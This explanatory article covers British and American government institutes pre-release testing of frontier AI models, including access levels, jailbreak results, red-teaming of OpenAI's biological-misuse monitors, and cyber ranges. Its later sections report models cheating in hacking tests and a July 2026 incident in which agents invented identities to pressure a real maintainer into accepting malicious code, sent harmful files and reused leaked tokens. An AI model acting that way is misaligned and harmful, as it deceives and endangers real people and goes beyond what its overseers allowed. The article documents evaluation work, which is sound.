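# Government testing of another country's frontier AI models before release

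## How one government comes to test another country's AI model

Since 2023 a few government institutes have tested frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, built by companies in other countries. Most frontier developers are American or Chinese. Some of the tests were pre-release, meaning that they took place before the public or ordinary customers could use the model (official texts also use the word "pre-deployment"). The home government is the government of the country where the developer is based, and the testing government is the one whose institute runs the tests. A government that wants to examine a model built by a company in its own country can pass a law as a last resort, but a foreign government mostly can't, so it needs the developer to agree to show it the model and the home government to allow this.

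So far the usual case is a British institute testing an American model, and the practice began there.

### What the institutes test for

Britain's testing body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the institute's account of roughly its first year of work, puts misuse first among its concerns. Testers check whether a model gives real help to someone who wants to make a chemical or biological weapon or break into computer systems. They also examine whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions on its own in ways that limit human oversight. They attack the model's safeguards, the training and filters that make it refuse or block dangerous requests. Some of the work concerns effects on ordinary users, such as how far a model can manipulate what people believe.

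Automated tests need little human labour. The model answers a prepared set of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a marking scheme that experts wrote. To test hacking ability, the institute relies heavily on "capture the flag" tasks, in which the model has software tools and must find an item hidden in a target computer system. Experts may then question the model themselves for days. Uplift studies are the slowest, because they compare how well people perform a task with the model's help and with, say, an internet search. A light round of tests takes a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting, whereas the most thorough kind can take several weeks. Few companies with a launch planned will want to wait that long, so the institute designs and reviews its tests, and drafts the outline of its report, before it receives the model.

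Testing a model before release is useful because the developer can still fix a fault through further training or a better filter, or withhold the model if the fault is serious enough. The risk of waiting until after release depends on whether the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and only lets other people send the model queries, so it can restrict or withdraw the model after launch, though someone may have misused it by then. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, and nobody can recall the copies.

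A test that finds no problems is only limited evidence that a model is safe. In TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, said the science of evaluation was not strong enough to rule out all risks with confidence. When the British government first described the institute's remit, it said the institute did not intend to declare any system "safe" and was not responsible for release decisions. Pinsent Masons' *AI safety risk testing regime agreed at safety summit* reproduces that description.

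### Levels of access

How much a tester can learn about a model depends on what the developer lets them access. Suppose an institute wants to know whether an unreleased model could help an amateur grow a dangerous virus.

With **ordinary queries**, the tester types in questions as a customer would, and the model runs on the developer's own computers. If the model refuses, the tester learns that the refusal holds against that wording, and can go on to try jailbreaks, the tricks users try to get round refusals. This is a fair test of the safeguards the public will meet but a poor test of the danger if those safeguards fail, since a model that refuses may still contain the dangerous knowledge, and somebody may find a working jailbreak a month after launch. The developer reveals fairly little beyond the new model's existence and some idea of how good it is. That is still commercially sensitive,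 and UK AISI uses one code name for each main company and another for each pre-release exercise.

The tester also reveals its questions to the company. According to TIME, British officials wanted assurances that company employees could not watch the tests, because some researchers worried that a company might then adjust its model to hide unsafe behaviour and pass. As a compromise, the companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to require individual testers to identify themselves, while the testers agreed to put no classified information into the models. Irving works within that last condition by asking about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. He argues that a model that can give detailed laboratory advice on the harmless virus can do the same for the dangerous one.

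**Safeguards-off access** means access to a version of the model with its refusals or filters reduced. The AI Security Institute asks for a "helpful-only" version, which hasn't been trained to refuse, alongside the version meant for the public. It also asks to be able to switch filters on and off and to fine-tune the model, or train it further on a narrow set of tasks. The model then answers questions it would otherwise refuse, such as one about a virus, and the tester can judge how good the answers are. By running the same questions with the safeguards on, the tester can also see how much difference the safeguards make. The institute considers this access essential, but concedes that it still falls far short of drawing out everything a determined, well-funded attacker might.

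Testing an unrestricted model carries more risk for the developer, which lends out a version it would not sell to anyone. A stolen login would give a stranger access to that version. The risk grows when the tester is a foreign state. Officials who can ask the model for help with a cyberattack, in order to measure that help, could in principle also use it. The same access allows both, so the developer has to trust the institute.

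The next kind of access is to **the model's reasoning and its filters**. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and developers often show customers only a summary. A tester who reads the full text has a better chance of telling whether a model lacks knowledge or is withholding it, and may find signs that the model treated the exercise as a test. The institute has raised the concern that models might in future fail particular tests in ways that misrepresent their abilities. Its published list of what testers need does not mention reasoning, but it does include regular discussions with the company's technical staff about the safeguards, and the results of the company's own tests. A tester who knows what a filter detects can target its weak points instead of guessing. Both kinds of disclosure carry risks for the developer beyond the test. Reasoning text is useful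 for distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities, and a description of a filter can also help people get round it.

The last kind of access is to **the weights**. A government that had them could run the model on its own secure machines, ask it classified questions, retrain it however it wanted, and study its internal workings directly. It would also have the company's product, since anyone with the weights can run, copy and alter the model.

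Britain did ask for model weights. In May 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, obtained a promise of pre-release access from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the following month he announced it as "early or priority access". TIME reported that his officials had not yet worked out what the phrase meant. When they requested the weights in later negotiations, the companies would not consider it. They had spent millions of dollars protecting their models from theft, and giving the weights to one government would have made it harder to refuse others, democratic or not. The officials soon found that they could run their planned tests through a chat interface, and they dropped the request. They privately admitted that they should never have made it. In early 2025 the institute lacked the staff and equipment to examine weights, but Irving said that it would ask again, "more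 intensely", if it came to need them.

A deeper level of access does not always include the shallower ones. A company might lend out a version without safeguards but still hide the model's reasoning. Open-weight models reverse the order, because their developers publish the weights, which closed developers guard most closely. Any government with the computers and staff can then test the model at the deepest level without asking, but it will usually have to wait for the release.

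### The two institutes and their legal standing

UK AISI began as a task force that Sunak's government set up in spring 2023, modelled on the country's COVID-19 vaccine unit. The task force became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and was renamed the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. The institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and says it has over 100 technical staff. TIME reported that it had £100 million in public funding, around ten times the budget of its American counterpart at the time.

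Despite its funding, the institute has no legal power to compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful models. The law had still not been passed that November, according to Hersey (2024) in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*. Two years later, access still rested on voluntary agreements, according to The Indian Express's *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, places legal requirements on general-purpose models. Britain has little jurisdiction over the companies in any case. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American group, and most of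 the other leading Western developers are American.

The effect on the institute's conduct is hard to measure. Irving told TIME that the institute wanted to preserve its relationships with the companies, and that this was difficult to avoid in "a purely voluntary regime". The institute often does not publish its results or what a company did about them, citing security and intellectual property. Those may well be the true reasons, but an outsider cannot rule out that it withholds this information to stay on good terms with the companies.

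The American body dates from the same time. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department, and the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* described the change as a pivot away from "safety". In July 2026 the center was still testing unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to CNA's *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*. The same article reported that the director had resigned after three months in the post. By November 2026 the center had no permanent leader, it had stopped publishing its research, and its staff were reporting to the White House, according to ABC News's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

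CAISI also first gained access through signed agreements rather than a statute, but it deals mostly with American companies. They have other reasons to stay on good terms with the US government, and Congress could legislate if they did not, a fallback Britain lacks.

### From Bletchley to the first agreements

Sunak's promise of May 2023 covered three companies and one government. The summit he hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November extended it to more of both and produced two texts. On the first day, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement on the risks of frontier AI. Fewer governments joined the second day's text, which dealt with testing: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, Britain and the European Union. The companies that joined were Amazon Web Services,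 Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Rappler reported that China, whose vice minister Wu Zhaohui had signed the declaration, was not present on the second day and did not put its name to the agreement on testing.

Sunak presented the agreement as the end of companies' freedom to "mark their own homework", in the words of the UK government's *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing*. The chair's statement, published as the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautious. In it, governments recognise a growing role in seeing that outside tests take place, before and after release, on models "developed within their countries". This gives the main role to the home government. Other governments would collaborate "as appropriate" if they have "aligned interests and relevant capabilities". Governments would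 also plan to share results, where they can do so safely, with countries where the model will be used. Nobody committed to handing over a particular model by a set date, and the statement contains no penalty for a company that releases a model untested.

In February 2024 AI companies were asking how long the British institute's tests would take and what would happen if it found a fault, according to a Financial Times report relayed by China Daily. People close to the companies stressed that the law did not require them to change or delay a release because of the tests. That spring Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given the institute a model before release, and that only Google DeepMind had. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the AI Safety Newsletter judged the most powerful publicly available model at the time, without any British testing beforehand. Jack Clark,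 one of Anthropic's founders, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement".

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published at the end of May, called the institute's reported difficulties "a major concern", though the committee did not know whether the reports were accurate. Neither the institute nor the companies said much in public. Later information is reasonably consistent with the reports. TIME learned from three people with knowledge of the matter that the institute had tested Google's Gemini Ultra before its launch. Anthropic agreed to pre-release testing fairly soon. When Perrigo profiled Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, the institute had completed two pre-release tests, one of them on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By January 2025 it had tested 16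 models, including at least three frontier models before release.

While the companies hesitated, the British and American governments signed a memorandum in April 2024. Their institutes would test models jointly, exchange staff and research findings, and share access to models, according to the AI Security Institute's *Announcing the UK and US AISI partnership*. Access was in principle the most valuable part for Britain, because most of the models it wanted to see were American. But at the time the American institute had no agreements with developers that it could share.

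In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute. The memoranda gave the institute access to each company's major new models "prior to and following their public release", according to Jowitt's *OpenAI, Anthropic To Share AI Models With US Government*. The institute also planned to work closely with its British partner to advise both companies on safety improvements. Britain could therefore take part in testing through the developers' home government as well as through its own understandings with the companies. Before the end of the year, the two institutes had jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1.

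## The joint US–UK tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024

UK AISI had already tested an earlier version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on its own before Anthropic released that version on 20 June 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* describes the test only briefly, saying that the institute examined a "near-final model" and shared its results with the American institute under the April memorandum. Hersey (2024), in *Anthropic shared latest AI model with UK AI safety institute*, called this a rare move. UK AISI told MLex, the news service Hersey writes for, that it would publish part of its results at some point.

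The addendum gives no British findings. Anthropic based its safety rating on its own tests of hacking, autonomous work, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. The model stayed below the thresholds of concern that the company had set in advance, so it was placed at the second level of the company's safety scale, which meant that Anthropic saw no risk of catastrophic harm.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Stein-Perlman's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* (2024), criticised the testers' access as "maximally shallow". Stein-Perlman had no direct evidence of this, but inferred it because he thought Anthropic would have mentioned any deeper access, and because the addendum described the techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal to the company. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off. Stein-Perlman worried that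 testers with shallow access might miss dangerous abilities that users would later find, since users have far more time and can use techniques invented after the testing.

His inference is plausible but unconfirmed. If he was right, the British results probably understated the model's capabilities. Anthropic warned that refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, and that even its internal techniques might not fully correct for this.

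### What the institutes had access to

In autumn 2024, UK AISI and the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), as CAISI was then called, tested two models in the same weeks and published their results jointly. Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, under the same name, on 22 October. The institutes published their results on 19 November in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a summary that accompanied a long technical report. OpenAI released o1 on 5 December, and the institutes' *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* appeared on 18 December, also with a technical report. Both companies received the findings before they released their models. The institutes wrote that they had "a limited period" of access to each model but did not give the number of days.

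The upgraded Sonnet came with its safeguards in place, but US AISI also had a helpful-only version that was not available to the public. In the technical report, US AISI and UK AISI mention using this version only to grade the ordinary model's answers, not to measure dangerous abilities. The published capability scores may therefore have come from a model that could refuse, even though at least one of the institutes had deeper access than Stein-Perlman thought Britain had in June. Anthropic later gave government testers more access, including to versions with no safeguards, according to its *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*.

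OpenAI supplied an early version of o1 without all the protections it planned for the public one. This version often made mistakes when it called software tools or formatted its output. In their report on o1, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) said they had adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a version better adapted to tools might score higher on many of the tests.

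The institutes compared each new model with publicly available models. Releasing a model that can do no more than these gives an attacker little new help. The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with the June version of Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and they compared o1 with those three models and the upgraded Sonnet.

In the first round, the institutes deliberately tuned their test software mainly to the two versions of Sonnet, which made them less likely to overlook a dangerous improvement in the new model. But any small lead Sonnet had over an OpenAI model might have come from the tuning.

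### How they ran the models

Many of the tests used the model as an agent, meaning it worked through a task in steps with software tools. At each step, the institutes' software sent the model a description of the task, a list of the tools and a record of everything it had done so far. The model replied with a command, usually after some written reasoning. The software ran the command on an isolated virtual computer and added the result to the record. This continued until the model finished the task or used up its allowance of messages. The tools included a command line, the programming language Python and a file editor. For hacking tasks, the model also had Ghidra, a program that helps analysts work out what compiled software does.

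A broken tool can make a capable model look weak, so staff ran practice tasks, read the records and fixed the faults they found before running the real tests. They missed some faults. In the Sonnet round, UK AISI had to repair its Python tool after the full run. It also found cases where the model had discovered the hidden item but submitted it in the wrong format because the instructions were ambiguous. UK AISI counted those cases as successes. In the o1 round, enough problems remained after the full run that the institutes went back to the practice tasks and then ran everything again.

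For hacking tasks, the main measure was the share of tasks that a model solved at least once in ten attempts, because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in has worked and try again if it hasn't. The institutes gave margins of one standard error, calculated from the spread of a model's scores across tasks and the number of tasks. This margin mainly reflects how the result might have changed with a different selection of tasks, and does not show how much better the model might have done with a better-designed agent.

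The main scores are now of historical interest because developers have since released far stronger models. In the table, "best other" means the highest score among the comparison models in that round.

| Test | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | Best other | o1 | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US AISI | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| Hacking, "technical non-expert" level | UK AISI | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
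| Hacking, "cybersecurity apprentice" level | UK AISI | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning programs | US AISI | 57% | 46% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering | UK AISI | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning | UK AISI | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

### Hacking

US AISI used Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from four professional-level hacking competitions, and allowed up to 100 messages per attempt. The upgraded Sonnet solved 13 of the challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. US AISI could not measure any difference between the upgraded Sonnet, which succeeded in an average of 26.5% of single attempts (±6.6 percentage points), and o1-preview, which succeeded in 25.8%.

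o1 solved 18 challenges, or 45% with a margin of 8 points, while the upgraded Sonnet and o1-preview solved 14 each. The margins overlap, but they mostly reflect the choice of challenges, which was the same for every model. It is more telling that o1 solved every challenge that any other model solved, as well as three in cryptography that none of them did. This was a real improvement, though a narrow one. In both rounds, no model solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read the records of the o1 round and gave their views on how realistic the challenges were.

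UK AISI had 47 challenges of its own. Fifteen came from a public competition, and the institute's staff and outside experts wrote the other 32 privately, partly to reduce the chance that the models had seen the answers in training. Experts rated each challenge by the skill it required. The ratings included "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer with little knowledge of security, and "apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience in the field.

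The upgraded Sonnet solved five of the 14 apprentice-level tasks (36%), and the old one solved four (29%). By the institutes' formula, the uncertainty on five successes in 14 is about 13 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the two models. All the models failed the three tasks rated above apprentice level.

o1 did worse than the upgraded Sonnet on the British challenges at both levels, although UK AISI considered it within the margin of error of the best comparison models in the separate skills it tested. (The o1 report's opening summary puts its apprentice-level score at 46%, but the detailed results and the public summary both give 36%.) A reader of the American results alone would have thought o1 the best hacker of the group, and a reader of the British results alone would not.

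UK AISI also had people help the upgraded Sonnet with tasks it had failed, to find out how much a human would need to contribute. In one apprentice-level task, the helpers told the model how to carry out the attack and gave it partly written code, but it still could not produce a working version. In a harder task, it consistently found two of the target's three weaknesses but showed no sign of being able to exploit the third, which was the core of the task. The institute published no such exercise for o1. It said that it could not assess the upper limit of o1's abilities in the time it had, and that more manual work would have given more insight.

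### Biology

Of the biology results, only the American ones are public. In both rounds, the institutes wrote that UK AISI was not publishing its biology findings "at this time" and gave no reason.

US AISI used five of the eight parts of LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. These contained 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences, 33 on cloning (joining pieces of DNA), 108 on laboratory protocols, 181 on scientific figures and 244 on data tables. Its developers had also given the test to human experts with doctoral-level training. Those experts could use outside tools on the sequence and cloning questions, so US AISI gave the models Python and some standard biology software for the same questions.

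The upgraded Sonnet scored well below the experts on cloning, protocols and figures, about level with them on tables, and slightly above them on sequences. The software made a large difference on the sequence questions but no clear difference on cloning. o1 appeared weaker than the experts on everything except tables, where it was about level. But when US AISI asked o1 each cloning question 20 times and took its most frequent answer, o1 matched the experts on cloning too.

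*Bio Risks and Broken Guardrails*, from the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, describes the first round's biology and safeguards results as "significant shortcomings" and stresses that the model could match experts when it had the right software. This is accurate for the sequence questions, but they concern ordinary research, and the institutes wrote that they had not tested knowledge of biological weapons. They thought studies of people doing laboratory work with a model's help would be better evidence of the risk.

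In the second round, US AISI also checked how much the multiple-choice format had raised the models' scores. It rewrote five groups of 40 sequence questions so that the model had to supply the answer. Most models' scores fell in most of the groups, which suggests that they had answered the multiple-choice versions partly by ruling out wrong options. A drawback of the new format was that it marked answers wrong even if they were off by one, which accounted for many of the points o1 lost.

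### Software and AI development

The institutes also tested whether the models could help build other AI systems. A model that is poor at hacking might still help someone train one that is good at it.

US AISI used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, in which an agent has to make a machine-learning program more accurate or faster. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting point, and 100% means matching the best human result. The upgraded Sonnet averaged 57%, plus or minus about 7 points, and the June version averaged 46% (48% in the report's summary). US AISI did not find the difference statistically significant. In the second round, o1 scored 48%, about the same as o1-preview and the upgraded Sonnet.

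UK AISI ran 14 groups of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and general reasoning, just over half of them adapted from METR, an American research organisation. Each task took human experts between five minutes and 20 hours. The upgraded Sonnet's clearest lead was in general reasoning. It succeeded in 5% of attempts at the long machine-learning tasks, while the other models failed every attempt.

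o1's low score in software engineering may have had more to do with the early version than with its underlying ability. One group of tasks requires the model to notice when a software tool is giving faulty results. o1 succeeded at 24% of attempts and the older o1-preview at 73%. o1 did better than o1-preview on questions that required it to browse the web and reason, so a general decline is unlikely. The faults in tool use that the institutes had described are a more likely cause, though they did not trace this particular result to them.

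The upgraded Sonnet was tested in both rounds, so its scores give some idea of how consistent the tests were. On the American machine-learning tasks, its score fell from 57% to 49%, and the June version's fell from 46% to 30%, even though US AISI had raised the limit from 60 messages to 100. On the British apprentice-level challenges, the upgraded Sonnet rose from 36% to 46%. The institutes had changed some of the tasks and settings between rounds, but these shifts are still as large as most of the differences between models in the table. The tests could have detected a large increase in ability but were too imprecise to rank models of similar strength.

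### Safeguards

The institutes tested safeguards only on the upgraded Sonnet. UK AISI used a jailbreak it had developed against the June version, without changing it. The upgraded model complied with 78% of a public set of harmful requests at the first attempt, and with 98% at least once in five attempts. On requests for help with crime, which the institute had written in consultation with the Home Office, the figures were 72% and 85%. The jailbreak did not make the model noticeably less capable. The model scored 60.6% on hard science questions without the jailbreak and 60.1% with it.

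US AISI tried four jailbreaks, including the same British one, and had the helpful-only model grade the answers from 1 (no help) to 5 (excellent help). Without a jailbreak, 98% of answers scored 1. With any of the four, at least half scored 4 or 5. In a trial on 50 answers, the grader gave the same score as US AISI's staff for 32 and came within one point for 47. Errors of that size could not explain the difference between the scores with and without a jailbreak.

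UK AISI concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's safeguards would not reliably stop a determined person from getting harmful answers. Both institutes added that other companies' models had the same weakness. They gave no reason for leaving safeguards out of the o1 tests. Testing them would have had limited value anyway, since the public version was to have protections that the early version tested lacked.

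### In what sense the tests were joint

MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks and described the testing as "parallel". This is fair, since the institutes called their tests "separate but complementary". Each chose and ran its own tasks and wrote up its own results, but they cooperated on methods, helped each other interpret the findings, and published under both names.

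The two institutes cooperated most closely on safeguards. US AISI used one jailbreak that UK AISI had developed and another that UK AISI had modified, and both institutes drew on the same public set of harmful requests. Both found the safeguards weak, which comes close to a replication, although they graded the answers differently. In the other areas, neither institute repeated the other's tests.

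Dividing the work let the institutes cover more ground during a short period of access, and each had resources the other lacked. UK AISI had private hacking challenges that no developer could have trained on, and US AISI could call on specialists from American security and health agencies. The companies still had to deal with two governments' tests, and the arrangement did not establish that one government would accept the other's result in place of its own.

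### What the tests could have changed

Both companies had the findings in time to act on them, but the institutes did not report that either company changed its model or launch plans as a result. The institutes did not recommend for or against release, and they cautioned against reading their results as showing whether a model was "safe or appropriate for release".

The capability results gave little reason to delay release. Both models performed roughly like models already on sale, except that o1 solved three more cryptography challenges, so withholding the models would have denied an attacker very little. The safeguards results gave more reason to act, and Anthropic may have made unreported changes, since the institutes had tested a pre-release version. But competing models could be jailbroken too, and a jailbreak does less damage when the model has limited abilities.

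If the upgraded Sonnet had shown a large jump in ability by solving the UK institute's tasks above apprentice level, Anthropic and both governments would have known before the model was released. Neither institute could have ordered a delay, but Anthropic would have found it harder to release the model and later claim ignorance.

Low scores were much less reassuring, because the institutes had tried only one basic agent design and spent far less on each task than a human expert would have cost. UK AISI had no tasks at the level of a state-backed hacker and did not test social engineering, which means tricking people into giving an attacker access. The institutes expected users to find ways to get more out of the models than the testers had, and planned more extensive tests after release.

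The findings appeared four weeks after the upgraded Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's, so the public could not use them to press for a delay.

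## What Britain tested in American models in 2025 and 2026

Each of the 2024 tests took place in a short period before a single launch. In May 2025, UK AISI began a longer project with OpenAI to test the safeguards meant to stop people from using its models to make biological weapons. The project continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user, in July and GPT-5 in August.

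### Safeguards against biological misuse

OpenAI needed these safeguards to work because it had decided to treat the reasoning version of GPT-5 as "High" capability in biology and chemistry, a level at which its risk rules require extra protections. It did so without definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm.

OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes much deeper access than either company was known to have given in 2024. UK AISI received helpful-only versions of the models, non-public prototypes of safeguards, and OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse. Testers could switch off individual protections to examine the others separately. They could also read the reasoning of the monitors, separate models that check conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI normally bans accounts that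 keep triggering its monitors, but it turned this off for the testers. VentureBeat wrote that the institute had access to ChatGPT Agent's own reasoning, but OpenAI mentions only access to the monitors' reasoning.

The testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on a range of forbidden questions instead of just one. They probed a prototype and reported what they found, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testers tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations of its system so that the testers could investigate particular results.

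The testing produced more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI fixed some by changing the product's engineering and others by correcting how it enforced its policies. It also retrained some of its classifiers, the filters that sort dangerous content from harmless. The universal jailbreaks UK AISI had found became a test set for measuring and improving the monitors. Testing the whole product was especially useful because it revealed settings that let harmful material in or out without triggering the monitors.

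By the end, according to OpenAI, UK AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal jailbreaks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, which would normally get an attacker banned. This is good evidence of improvement, though it is OpenAI's own account and includes no before-and-after measurements.

AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a sceptical commentary, pointed out that it was unclear how hard it would be to find new weaknesses once OpenAI had fixed the reported ones. The testers' experience in the final rounds partly answers this. But in February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so experts, at least, could still get past the defences.

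### The Last Ones

UK AISI's hacking tests also became more demanding. In 2024 every model failed the few test tasks above the level of a junior professional. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete a year earlier, according to UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

Those tasks test one skill at a time, whereas a real attacker has to combine many. The institute therefore built The Last Ones, a cyber range (a simulated computer network) that represents a company's network. The agent starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. To do this, it has to work out what is on the network, exploit weaknesses, obtain login details, move from one machine to another and analyse unfamiliar software. The institute divides the attack into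 32 steps and estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them all.

An agent that gets stuck still earns credit for how far it got. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) groups the steps into nine milestones for scoring, while the institute's own results give the average number of steps completed and the number of attempts that reached the end. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text a model reads and writes. The software condenses the record of earlier work so the agent can keep working for that long.

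Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, doing so in three of ten attempts and completing 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished the range in three of ten attempts, and that a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in six. The newer version also completed a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower involves systems that control physical equipment, but the earlier version had got stuck on its ordinary computer sections.

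Three successes against six is weak evidence of improvement when each version had only ten attempts. By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time. The result on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. The Decoder reported that Anthropic had also rolled out the newer version to partners. A developer can evidently make a model much better at hacking without renaming it, so a test of an early version may be out of date by the time customers receive the model.

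The range is easier than a well-run company's network because it has no defenders, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off alarms. UK AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access to them, but could not say whether it would succeed against strong defences. However, performance was still improving at the 100-million-token limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might get further.

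The institute was running out of tasks hard enough to measure the newest models. It limits its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at the six longest, which take human experts eight hours or more. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and both Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then far exceeded that trend.

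Models sometimes scored well without solving tasks in the intended way. On 21 July 2026 the institute published a study of cheating in its hacking tests. All five American models in the study took prohibited actions or unintended shortcuts in some runs, from 7.8% of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. Four days later, agents in another of the institute's tests began breaking the rules on the real internet.

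### The July 2026 incident

UK AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two cyber ranges to compare a new range with an existing one. It switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous hacking activity, and gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools as a human attacker would. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

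Most of the actions were part of a Mythos 5 agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve its proposed change. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent harmful files to real people. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others on the same task, and later agents used accounts it had left behind. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol registered accounts with outside services and used a login token that another company's agent had left in public.

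UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. None of the agents broke out of their isolated environment, since the institute had deliberately given them internet access.

Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs. This is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not fully independent, as some agents found and used what others had left. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without breaking the rules. UK AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make such behaviour more likely, but some agents behaved this way even when they had the instructions needed for the intended solution.

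Nobody had asked the agents to deceive anyone. The instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not specify what they could do on the internet. It also remains unclear to what extent the agents treated the people they contacted as real or as part of an exercise. If Mythos 5 took them to be fictional, the incident is weaker evidence that it would knowingly deceive people, although the danger to the maintainer, a real person, was the same.

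The incident also showed that testers can create risks. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, said that UK AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies". The institute had connected models to the internet in configurations that the developers did not sell, and it had no system for monitoring the agents as they worked. The activity began on 25 July. The institute's security staff noticed unusual data transfers on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. UK AISI had considered open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

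OpenAI says UK AISI told it about the incident on 3 August, six days after the discovery and one day before both organisations published their accounts. A developer that lends a foreign government a model with reduced safeguards therefore relies on that government to notice when something goes wrong and tell the company promptly. If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have harmed users in many countries, and the attack would have come from a British government system running an American company's model.

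Private testers and developers have had similar accidents. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) covered the British disclosure and one from a second tester, which OpenAI identified as the security company Irregular. Irregular had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access, and a model broke into a real website whose address matched the name of a fictional target. Earlier in July, OpenAI's own agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

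After the incident, UK AISI began building tighter controls on what its hacking agents could reach online, and monitoring that could block an action in progress. OpenAI said it would review how it handled outside testers' requests for internet access and reduced safeguards. The review may lead to better precautions, but it could also make deep access harder to get.

### GPT-6 Astra

UK AISI had tested models for unwanted behaviour before the incident. In November 2025 it published tests of whether three Anthropic models, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, acted against their users' intentions. It then used a simulation to test OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for behaviour much like that seen in July.

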